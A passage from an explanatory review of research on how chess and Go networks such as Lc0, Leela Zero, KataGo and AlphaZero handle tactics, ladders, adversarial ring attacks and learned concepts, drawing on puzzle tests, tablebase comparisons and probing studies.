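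Accuracy rose from 93.85% to 94.87% on the 100,000 puzzles, and from 60.0% to 62.7% on 20,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings of 2400 or more. The most visible gain was on mates in four, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. Playing strength barely changed. The main version gained 12 ± 8 Elo, and a version without the adjustment for certainty gained 17 Elo.

In a control experiment, training on puzzles made the network better at solving them but weaker at playing games. Miłosz and colleagues trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps, leaving out all the test puzzles. The resulting network made the largest tactical gains in the study, reaching 96.8% on the general set and 68.0% on the hard one, but lost about 258 Elo. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop in playing strength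 to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those the network's own play produces. Puzzles also differ from most game positions in always containing a decisive move.

The self-play version's tactical gains came almost entirely from positions where the original network had nearly chosen the solution. In 71% of the positions the original network got wrong, it had ranked the solution second. Fine-tuning corrected 29% of these errors, 11% of those where the solution ranked third, and none of the 186 where it ranked sixth or lower. It also corrected none of the 390 errors where the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%. In the positions it corrected, the wrong move's probability had typically been only 6.5 percentage points higher than the solution's, compared with 24 points in those that stayed wrong.

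One of the corrected puzzles begins with a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three. The original policy ranked the sacrifice third, but when Miłosz and colleagues ran the original value network on the position after each candidate move, it gave the sacrifice an expected score of 100% and the alternatives at most 62%. Sandmann and colleagues found that in some failures of this kind, a middle layer of T82 already favours the solution and later layers override it.

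Fine-tuning mostly changed the order of moves that BT4 already considered, so the rise from 77% to 81% on mates in four doesn't show that it learned to look further ahead. In the unpenalised version, the probability of sampling the whole line rose from 91.5% to 99.3% for mates in one but fell from 16.1% to 1.1% for mates in five. The number of layers stayed the same, so a network's success at a given length depends heavily on its training as well as on how many steps it can compute.

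### Endgames with known answers

Puzzles come with a solution but rarely list every other move that works. Databases called tablebases provide this information for endgames with up to seven pieces, all of which computers have solved. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Lc0 on nine types of three- and four-piece endgame, covering every position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so choosing a slower win was not a mistake. The network belonged to T60, an older convolutional series, so the results do not carry over directly to T82 or BT4.

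In queen against rook, the raw policy made a mistake in 4,011 of 1,579,833 positions, or about one in 400. Searching with 400 simulations reduced this to 46 mistakes, and 1,600 simulations reduced it to one. Haque and colleagues also tested a version of the network that had received only 60 updates since random play. It made 141,104 mistakes without search but only 3,750 with 400 simulations, slightly fewer than the fully trained network made without search.

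They then sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of moves by both sides until mate, with the winner playing as fast as possible and the loser holding out as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. In queen against rook, search with 400 simulations corrected every shallow error and left mistakes only at the greater depths, as expected of a search that looks a limited distance ahead.

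The raw policy, by contrast, had its highest error rate at depths that few positions in the tablebase share, even when the depth was low and the positions should have been easy. Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, concludes that the number of positions at a depth predicts the raw network's accuracy better than the depth itself. The pattern appeared in all six four-piece endgames and in a sample from one five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen. This is consistent with the network having learned best the kinds of positions that came up most often in training.

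A tablebase contains every legal position once, while the network trained on positions that arose in its own games. The two distributions may differ greatly, and Haque left counting the training positions to future work. The rule for mistakes also makes some deep positions easier than they look. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, mate is 131 moves away, counting both sides. The raw policy finds a winning move there, but White has only four legal moves, and two of them win.

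Two of Haque's examples show how little the depth of a win can matter to the raw policy. In the first, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1 against White's king on a7 and queen on d3. A queen check on g1 forces mate within five moves by both sides, while a check on a1 only draws. The policy gives the drawing move 10.65% and the winning one 9.74%, so it misses a short win by less than a percentage point. In the second, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins in 33 moves, and the policy gives it 35.6%, against 34.8% for a king move that draws. The policy is right this time, but so small a margin is hardly evidence that it calculated the win. MCTS prefers the king move until about 2,700 simulations, when it has searched far enough past both pawns' promotions to confirm the win.

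### What accuracy can say about mechanism

Behavioural tests can show that a network has not simply memorised the answers to chess puzzles. The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data. They conclude that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The result shows that the network generalises to new boards, but it could do so by recognising tactical motifs, which depend on the relation between a few pieces and not on the rest of the board.

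Varying the number of layers gives a more direct test. Ruoss and colleagues reasoned that if a transformer spreads a repeated calculation, such as search, over its layers, more layers should allow a deeper calculation. They trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same total number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Several steps of computation clearly help, but adding layers beyond about sixteen brings no further benefit. Detecting complex patterns also takes several layers, because a network first has to find the pieces, then their lines of attack, then combinations of those lines. Since the total size was fixed, the deeper networks had narrower layers, which could hide a benefit from further steps.

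BT4's accuracy on mate puzzles does not drop suddenly as the mates get longer. These puzzles may be too short to reveal a limit, because at one layer per move, even the nine moves of a mate in five would fit within its 15 layers. If each move needed several layers, BT4 would reach its limit sooner, but at a different length in each puzzle, depending on how much of the line was familiar. Its average accuracy over thousands of puzzles could then still decline gradually.

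Solution length is also correlated with other sources of difficulty, such as how rare a combination is in training. The trend can even reverse with a different kind of puzzle. On one set of composed problems, networks solved the deeper mates more often than the shorter ones. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how much calculation a network has to do.

A better behavioural test would keep the pattern and the length fixed and change only one distant detail that decides whether the line works. In the knight sacrifice on g6, that detail could be the black bishop on d2 that spoils the mate. A network that follows the line should respond to the change wherever the bishop stands, while one that relies on learned exceptions should do well with common defences and fail with rare ones. Even this would not be conclusive, because a large enough collection of exceptions could produce the same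 behaviour as calculation. In Go, the ladder comes close to such a test because the attack always follows the same simple pattern, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether it succeeds.

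## Ladders and liberty counting: where Go networks fail

A ladder in Go is a chase in which both players repeat the same few moves until the defender either is trapped at the edge of the board or reaches a friendly stone. It is often the first tactic a beginner learns, but programs that beat professionals have misread it.

### How a ladder works

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points where the board's lines cross, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with only one liberty is in atari. If the opponent fills that liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

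In *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), the forum user xela tested Leela Zero on a position that shows how a ladder works. Columns are lettered, omitting I, and rows are numbered from the bottom. A black stone on F4 has white stones to its left and below it, so its liberties are F5 and G4. White plays G4, which puts the stone in atari. Black's only way to save it is to extend to F5, which gives the group liberties at F6 and G5. White plays F6, Black extends to G5, White plays H5, Black extends to G6, and White plays G7. The head of the black group now looks the same as it did four moves earlier, but one point higher and one point further right. White has to fill the correct liberty each time. If White had answered F5 with G5, Black could have extended to F6 and had three liberties, which is enough to escape.

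The staircase climbs towards the top right corner. If Black has no help there, the group runs out of room and White captures all of it, so every extension has only made Black's loss bigger. If Black has a stone on Q16, called a ladder breaker, Black extends to Q15 on the 42nd move of the ladder, connects to that stone and escapes. White is left with a long string of weak stones that Black can attack two at a time. Q16 is 12 rows above F4, and the first moves of the ladder look the same with or without the stone there. A ladder that crosses the whole board can take about 60 moves to read, according to xela.

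### Following the moves or scanning the diagonal

For a person, the length is no great obstacle. Each side has only one sensible move at each turn, so there is a single line to follow and a single rule to repeat. Experienced players can also take a shortcut. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread that MikeKyle started, John Fairbairn writes that people mostly use a "rule of six", by which only stones inside a diagonal band six points wide can affect the ladder. (Another strong player in the thread had only a vague idea of what the rule was.)

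A network could also judge a ladder in either of these ways. If it followed the chase at one layer per move, it would need 42 layers to reach the breaker on Q16. Leela Zero's networks have two convolutional layers per block plus one layer at the input, so a 20-block network has 41 layers, one too few.

Scanning takes much less computation. In the same thread, the user moha suggests that a network could find the nearest stone along one diagonal and compare its colour and distance with those of the nearest stone on the next diagonal. Information can travel one diagonal step per layer, so about a dozen layers would be enough to reach Q16. The network would still have to learn an intermediate concept such as "closest stone along this diagonal" and coordinate several layers to compute it, which moha thinks is close to the limit of what training can find. A network that scanned successfully would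 give the right answer about a position 42 moves away without representing the moves in between.

### From AlphaGo to ELF OpenGo

According to the discussion in MikeKyle's thread, the first AlphaGo did not have to learn ladders because hand-written code worked them out and gave the network two inputs, one for moves that capture in a ladder and one for moves that escape. AlphaGo Zero dropped both inputs because DeepMind wanted to show that a program could play at the top level without hand-crafted features. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, also left them out.

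DeepMind noted that its program learned ladders late in training, according to a Facebook AI Research (2019) article on ELF OpenGo. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that Facebook's program also learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them, despite training on about 20 million games against itself. An early version, using about 80,000 simulations per move, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. During these games, its estimate of its own chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at these moments but could not keep it.

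Facebook AI Research also tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions and concluded that the network probably learned ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra length, rather than learning a pattern that carries over to new cases. The result suggests that the network had no general rule for ladders, but doesn't show that it memorised them. A convolutional network's layers do not share weights, so even a network that followed the chase move by move would have to learn each further step separately.

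Facebook AI Research also explains why the search does not make up for the network's weakness. Even if the network gives every correct move a high probability, the probability of the whole sequence is low. At 90% per move, a 60-move ladder has a probability of about 0.2%. The real difficulty is somewhat less than this figure suggests, because MCTS shifts its simulations towards lines with good values. The search therefore depends heavily on whether the value network correctly evaluates the position halfway through a ladder.

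Self-play may be a poor way to learn ladders. In January 2018, Uberdude posted in the thread *Leela Zero Stuck* about a game in which Leela Zero had trouble with ladders against a human opponent. Bill Spight replied that two players with the same blindness have difficulty learning from each other to overcome it. kwhyte predicted that the network would first learn to assume that unclear ladders work, because running from a ladder that works is the worse mistake. In xela's later thread, Uberdude recalls that Leela Zero did tend to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as broken. A program that could read the ladder on the board would not need either rule of thumb.

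### Policy, value and simulations in Leela Zero

For the 2020 experiments, xela modified Leela Zero to record every variation it examined. The tests used two positions with the same stones in the lower left corner. In one, the ladder works, so White should start it at G4. In the other, Black has stones on Q16 and R17, and G4 is a mistake. Seven networks from different stages of training each ran 2,000 simulations.

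| Network | Blocks | Probability of G4, ladder works | Probability of G4, ladder broken | Simulations on G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
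| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

In the first six networks, the policy's probability for G4 barely depends on whether the ladder works. The smaller ones avoid the mistake only because the search follows the ladder to its end. Network 57 needed just over 500 simulations to rank another move above G4.

The networks with 10 to 20 blocks did worse than the smaller ones, and network 116 shows why. Its policy was concentrated enough to cut the reading short but not accurate enough to judge whether the ladder worked. After White's G4, the policy gave Black's escape at F5 only 6%, far less than it gave two moves in distant corners, so the escape received just 34 simulations. These followed the ladder for several steps. The value network then gave White a 79% chance of winning, although the ladder was broken, and the search spent its remaining simulations elsewhere.

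The value network can misjudge a ladder until the stones are captured. In the working ladder, network 91 still gave Black a 69% chance of winning one move before White captured the entire group. After the capture, it gave White a 100% chance. Network 45, the weakest, failed even in the working ladder because it kept putting the black stones in atari from the wrong side. It still chose the wrong move when xela ran it for a million simulations, of which 967,909 went to that move and only 13,831 to G4.

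Only the 40-block network gave the right answer in both positions without any reading, and xela wondered whether a larger network would be enough. But the two positions also differ in the colours of the stones in all three other corners, so the network might be responding to something other than the ladder's path. Uberdude suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changed exactly when the breaker stopped working.

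Another participant, ez4u, tried something similar with a later network, number 266. Starting from the working ladder after White's G4, ez4u added a black breaker at P15, directly in the ladder's path. White could have ended the ladder by capturing the F4 stone, but Leela Zero's preferred move was Q14, which attacks the breaker without restoring the ladder. After 1.3 million simulations, the search had tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. Once ez4u played F5 on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 simulations. The search could read the ladder, but it almost never tried the escape because the policy gave F5 so little probability.

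This also limits search in ordinary games. A ladder that begins several moves into a variation may get only a few simulations, and the search has to solve it again in every other variation where it appears.

### KataGo's ready-made answers

KataGo's 15-block network handled ez4u's position correctly in 252 simulations, helped by the hand-coded inputs that Wu had brought back. Of the 18 numbers that KataGo's original network receives for each point of the board, three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder now, or could have captured one or two turns earlier, and one marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Another three mark stones whose groups have exactly one, two or three liberties. Ordinary code calculates all of these before the network runs.

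In two-day training runs, removing the game-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,168 Elo. Wu removed them all together, so the result does not show how much the ladder inputs contribute alone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which studied a much stronger KataGo network from 2022, still lists marked ladder stones among the network's inputs and describes KataGo's ladder problem as solved. The programmer supplied that solution, so KataGo's correct ladder play is almost no evidence about whether its network looks ahead.

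### Liberties counted twice

Counting liberties requires no look-ahead, because they are all on the board. Networks count them well for small groups. With very large groups in slightly unusual shapes, programs occasionally miss that one player can capture on the next move, in positions that an intermediate human player would judge correctly. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem but leave a related one with groups that form a ring.

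Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on the 2023 post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Since convolutional layers only link neighbouring points, a natural way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. If the total arriving from the east is three and a stone has one more liberty above it, the layer passes four to the west. Totals also travel from west to east. This works in a group shaped like a line or a tree because every path ends and each liberty enters a given total only once.

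In a ring of stones, the running total can return to where it started and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and five liberties. One lap takes 20 layers and gives a total of five, but a network with 40 blocks has about 80 such layers. After four laps the total would be 20, and a group in serious danger would look safe. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

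Training gives little reason to learn it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method is right more than 99.9% of the time. (Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common, and a few layers can recognise them directly.)

The post's writer doubted that this fully explained the errors, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When he opened the ring in positions that KataGo had misjudged, the errors disappeared, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He also tried positions with closed rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another AlphaZero replication, and all three misjudged them badly.

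These edits are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, since a network could misjudge rings for some other reason. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation but acknowledged that he had not directly confirmed the mechanism. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compared a KataGo network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were fairly similar until layer 26, where a few channels (sets of numbers that the layer computes across the whole board) diverged sharply. This narrows down where the network responds to the ring but doesn't show what it calculates there.

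### Games that search did not save

The same researchers had discovered the weakness by training a program to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its opponent's replies. The program draws KataGo into surrounding a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

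The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 when it used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was usually above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

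More search therefore helps, but very slowly, probably because capturing a ring is much less forced than a ladder. White can play the moves around the ring in many orders, and Black can play elsewhere at almost every turn because the ring seems safe. The search has to find the dangerous sequence among many harmless ones, and the value network's estimate doesn't reflect the danger until that sequence is nearly complete. The liberty inputs may also come too late, since they mark a group only once it is down to three liberties.

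In the ladder results, whether search corrected an error also depended on the network. A few hundred simulations corrected the smaller Leela Zero networks when the policy gave the critical moves enough probability for search to keep exploring them, but the error remained after more than a million simulations when the policy gave those moves very little probability.

People can also use the ring strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

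### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with dangerous rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested adversaries against newer versions of KataGo. One, which uses a larger and more elongated ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations without using a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no good reason, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

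Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo against nine successive adversaries, strengthening each side in turn. The final version defeated all the adversaries it had trained against, but the next one won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations, again by capturing a ring. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had made the weakness harder to exploit. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size, location and the stones inside them. To human players these differences are minor, yet defending against one kind of ring did not reliably protect KataGo against the next. Shih and Wu (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, still cite these attacks as evidence of imperfections in AlphaZero-style programs. (This Wu is Ti-Rong Wu, not KataGo's developer.)

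The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer transformer, in which distant points can exchange information within a single layer, and trained it on its own games. With 32,768 simulations per move, the new network played at about the level of top professionals. Even with twice as many, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer.

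Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and suspect self-play training instead. Their result rules out the idea that the weakness exists only because convolutions are local, but the other half of Wu's explanation could still hold, because rings are presumably just as rare in a transformer's self-play games. A transformer can also learn to add up liberties from neighbour to neighbour if that almost always gives the right answer.

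## Which game concepts AlphaZero learns, and when

Wu's explanation of the ring errors is a claim about what a network computes internally, so game results alone cannot settle it. Probes examine those computations more directly. For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained thousands of probes on AlphaZero's chess network to find out which human chess concepts it represents, how deep in the network they appear, and when in training it learns them.

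### Reading a concept from the activations

In this study, a concept is any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 116 such rules and took 93 more from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. Its evaluation function adds up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), defines them all.

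The network has 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each, and every block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each square. A probe for a concept c is a weighted sum of one block's activations z:

g(z) = w · z + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The chess network doesn't change. McGrath and colleagues kept the probes simple because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself.

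The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. The score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions contained the concept, and the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 50% counts as 0 and 90% as 0.8.

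Repeating this for every block and for many saved versions of the network, from its random starting state to one million training steps, gives a grid of scores for each concept. The grid contains two controls. Probes on the raw input show how much of a score comes from the board encoding itself, and probes on the untrained network show how much comes from mixing the input at random. As a third control, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers, and those probes scored zero everywhere. A second training run produced very similar grids.

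### What the network learned

Early in training, probes can barely predict Stockfish's total evaluation. Their scores start to climb after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on, a probe on block 10 explains more than 75% of the variation. Many other concepts are also hard to predict until about 32,000 steps. After that, probe scores rise quickly across the first blocks and level off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select the move or compute something that was not on their list of concepts. If the network looks ahead, the later blocks would be a natural place for it, but these probes reveal little about them.

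Some concepts never became readable. The number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop had a low score even at its best, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of these involved pawns. The penalty on the probes' weights may partly explain this, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them. By contrast, probes could read the number of pieces on the board directly from the input, so high scores for that concept are not evidence that the network learned it.

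In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threat and material terms peak in an early block and then fall sharply. The network may use this information for later calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Stockfish's threat term also weights each threat by how much it matters, and AlphaZero's network may weight threats differently.

### Threats and moves not yet played

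A few of the concepts involve a move that nobody has played yet, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Probes predict both accurately.

Queen captures become easier to decode from the network over the first several blocks. The geometry of the board is a better explanation for this than a move-by-move calculation. Each convolution links only neighbouring squares, so the earliest blocks can detect a capture by a nearby piece but not by a bishop in the far corner. More blocks let the network combine information from more distant squares, which does not in itself mean that it considers later moves.

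Accuracy for the mate threat also keeps rising through the later blocks. In the 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself had learned to look at least one move ahead. In the 2022 version, they wrote more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

The caution is justified, because a mate threat is a fact about the present position. If an enemy queen can reach a protected square next to the king and the king has no way out, the network can detect this without representing the board after the queen has moved. The probe might even rely on something that often accompanies mate threats, such as an enemy queen close to an exposed king. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two also tend to occur together there.

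Another group of concepts records whether the player in the original game made a capture on a given square on the next move. This concerns a future event, but that move is the one the policy network is trained to choose.

The probes' errors hint that AlphaZero's network anticipates some captures. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors, the top 0.05% of test positions, of the block 10 probe for Stockfish's total evaluation. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The researchers relate this to queen exchanges. When one side has captured and the other has not yet recaptured, a piece count is wrong by a whole queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to correct for this because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network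 has to account for the recapture. The probe was meant to predict Stockfish's evaluation, but the activations it used apparently already counted the queen as lost.

The researchers tried this combination of concept, block and training step first, so they did not select it for its striking result. The result would amount to looking one move ahead, and even a rule of thumb that discounts any piece under attack would have the same effect.

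### A burst of opening knowledge

To see which concepts matter to the value network, the researchers fitted its output v with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concepts and w gives their weights. With only the differences in piece counts as input, the weights settled close to the usual textbook values of the pieces after 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader terms, material and space began to matter at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 on.

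AlphaZero learned openings at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the two most popular first moves, pushing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, within about 30,000 steps. The combined probability of four common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The exact timing would shift if the networks that generate the self-play games were updated more or less often.

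The network can choose a good opening move without calculating far enough ahead to see its benefits, because it can store what it learned from many earlier searches and game results. Differences between training runs suggest that it does this. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave almost as much to the other reply. Such strong and conflicting preferences look more like the product of reinforcement during self-play than of a fresh calculation.

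Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, examined games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to its better grasp of material. The 128,000-step version seemed much better than the 64,000-step one at telling which attacks would succeed. But AlphaZero searches when it plays, so these games don't show how much of its tactical skill came from the network and how much from the search.

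### Factors without labels

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think of looking for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks activations down into recurring patterns without being told what they mean:

Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of Z contains the 256 activations for one square of one position. F contains 36 patterns, called factors, and Ω records how strongly each factor is present on each square. No entry may be negative, so factors can add up but not cancel. Each of the 20 blocks had 36 factors, making 720 to interpret.

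Several of the early factors concern possible moves. One factor tracks the player's diagonal moves and another tracks the opponent's. In the first block, these factors cover moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear in later blocks. A factor in block 3 seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help work out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, such as taking an undefended queen.

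The network thus appears to represent the opponent's options from early on, but these are the moves the opponent could make on the current board if the player passed. Following a line would require representing the opponent's reply to a particular candidate move, and none of the factors the researchers describe does this. The researchers interpreted the factors by looking at sample positions, and they consider such interpretations provisional until tested quantitatively. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained.

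### Readable but perhaps not used

A position already contains all the information needed to compute any concept that depends only on the position. The network can't add to that information, but it can rearrange it so that a simple probe can read it. A rise in the probe's score between the input and block 10 therefore shows that the network has partly computed the concept or something closely related.

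A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose a move. A low score is also hard to interpret. Suppose one of the 256 channels marks the opponent's queen, wherever it stands, whenever the player can capture it. The network would represent the concept perfectly, but a probe limited to a few weights might read the channel only on the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss the other cases. There is also no score between 0 and 1 above which a concept counts as present.

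A study of Go shows how easily probes pick up related information. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 games with comments by human reviewers. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned a particular Go term. They did this for two networks, one trained on human games and the other ELF OpenGo. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

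"Pincer", a type of attack near the corner, scored 0.91 in both networks, and "atari" scored 0.69 and 0.73. "Force", a term for moves that require an immediate response, scored only 0.58, though it also has everyday meanings that make it harder to predict. Tomlin and colleagues included ordinary words as controls, and one of them, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, compared with an average of about 0.7 for Go terms. Reviewers presumably use the word more in certain kinds of position, and the probe recognises those positions, so the high score doesn't show that the networks have a concept of the word.

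Simple board patterns, such as walls of stones, were easiest to read from early layers, while the reviewers' terms were easiest to read from later ones. This fits the idea that later layers contain more abstract information, but again doesn't show how the networks use this information. Tomlin and colleagues note that a study of Hex by Forde and colleagues (2022) went further by combining probes with tests of the program's behaviour.

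Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention. One option is to change the board, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger also exposes the king to check. McGrath and colleagues also considered changing the network's activations directly, but warned that this could put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, where its output may be meaningless.

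### Concepts drawn from lines of play

Many chess plans only become visible over several moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in whole lines instead of single positions. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't yet know.

For each starting position, they ran AlphaZero's search and took two lines from its tree, the one it preferred and one it rejected. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the rejected line had to be clearly worse, either in its estimated value or in its number of visits. They then ran the network on every position along both lines. Writing z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line, they solved

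minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and T is 5 or 10. The solution v is a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the rejected one. (Setting v to zero also meets these conditions, so some further requirement has to exclude it.) For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, to narrow down the possible solutions.

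In an invented example, a layer has only three activations. After one move, they are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (1, 6, 2) and (3, 4, 2), respectively. The vector (0, 1, 0) satisfies both conditions because the second activation is higher in the preferred line each time. Neither of the other activations, given a positive weight, could satisfy both conditions alone.

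AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 activations, and one starting position supplies at most a few dozen conditions, so a vector that satisfies them will almost always exist, whether or not it represents anything general. Schut and colleagues therefore used several filters to decide which vectors to keep.

They first limited the search to positions where AlphaZero's final network and a version 75 Elo weaker preferred different moves, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late. For each vector, they then collected other positions where the same inequalities held. They looked for a student, an earlier version of the network that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. In the examples they show, students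 trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on concept positions also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit may be that the selected positions make good training material.

The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the last block before the network splits into its two heads, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. They kept a vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games, which removed another 27.1%.

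In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also derived vectors from puzzles that people had labelled by strategic theme, then added a small amount of the matching vector to the network's activations as it solved puzzles on that theme. The network chose the right move more often, and the vectors that had best fitted new examples helped most. This is evidence that such vectors can influence the choice of move, but the test did not include the newly discovered concepts.

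These concepts come closer to look-ahead than those of McGrath and colleagues because they describe how a position develops over several moves. But the moves come from the external search, and the network receives each later position as input. The two lines are identical at the starting position, so comparing them can't reveal whether the network already represents where they lead. To show that, a probe would have to find later moves in the activations for the starting position alone, as Jenner and colleagues tried to do with T82.

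### Four grandmasters

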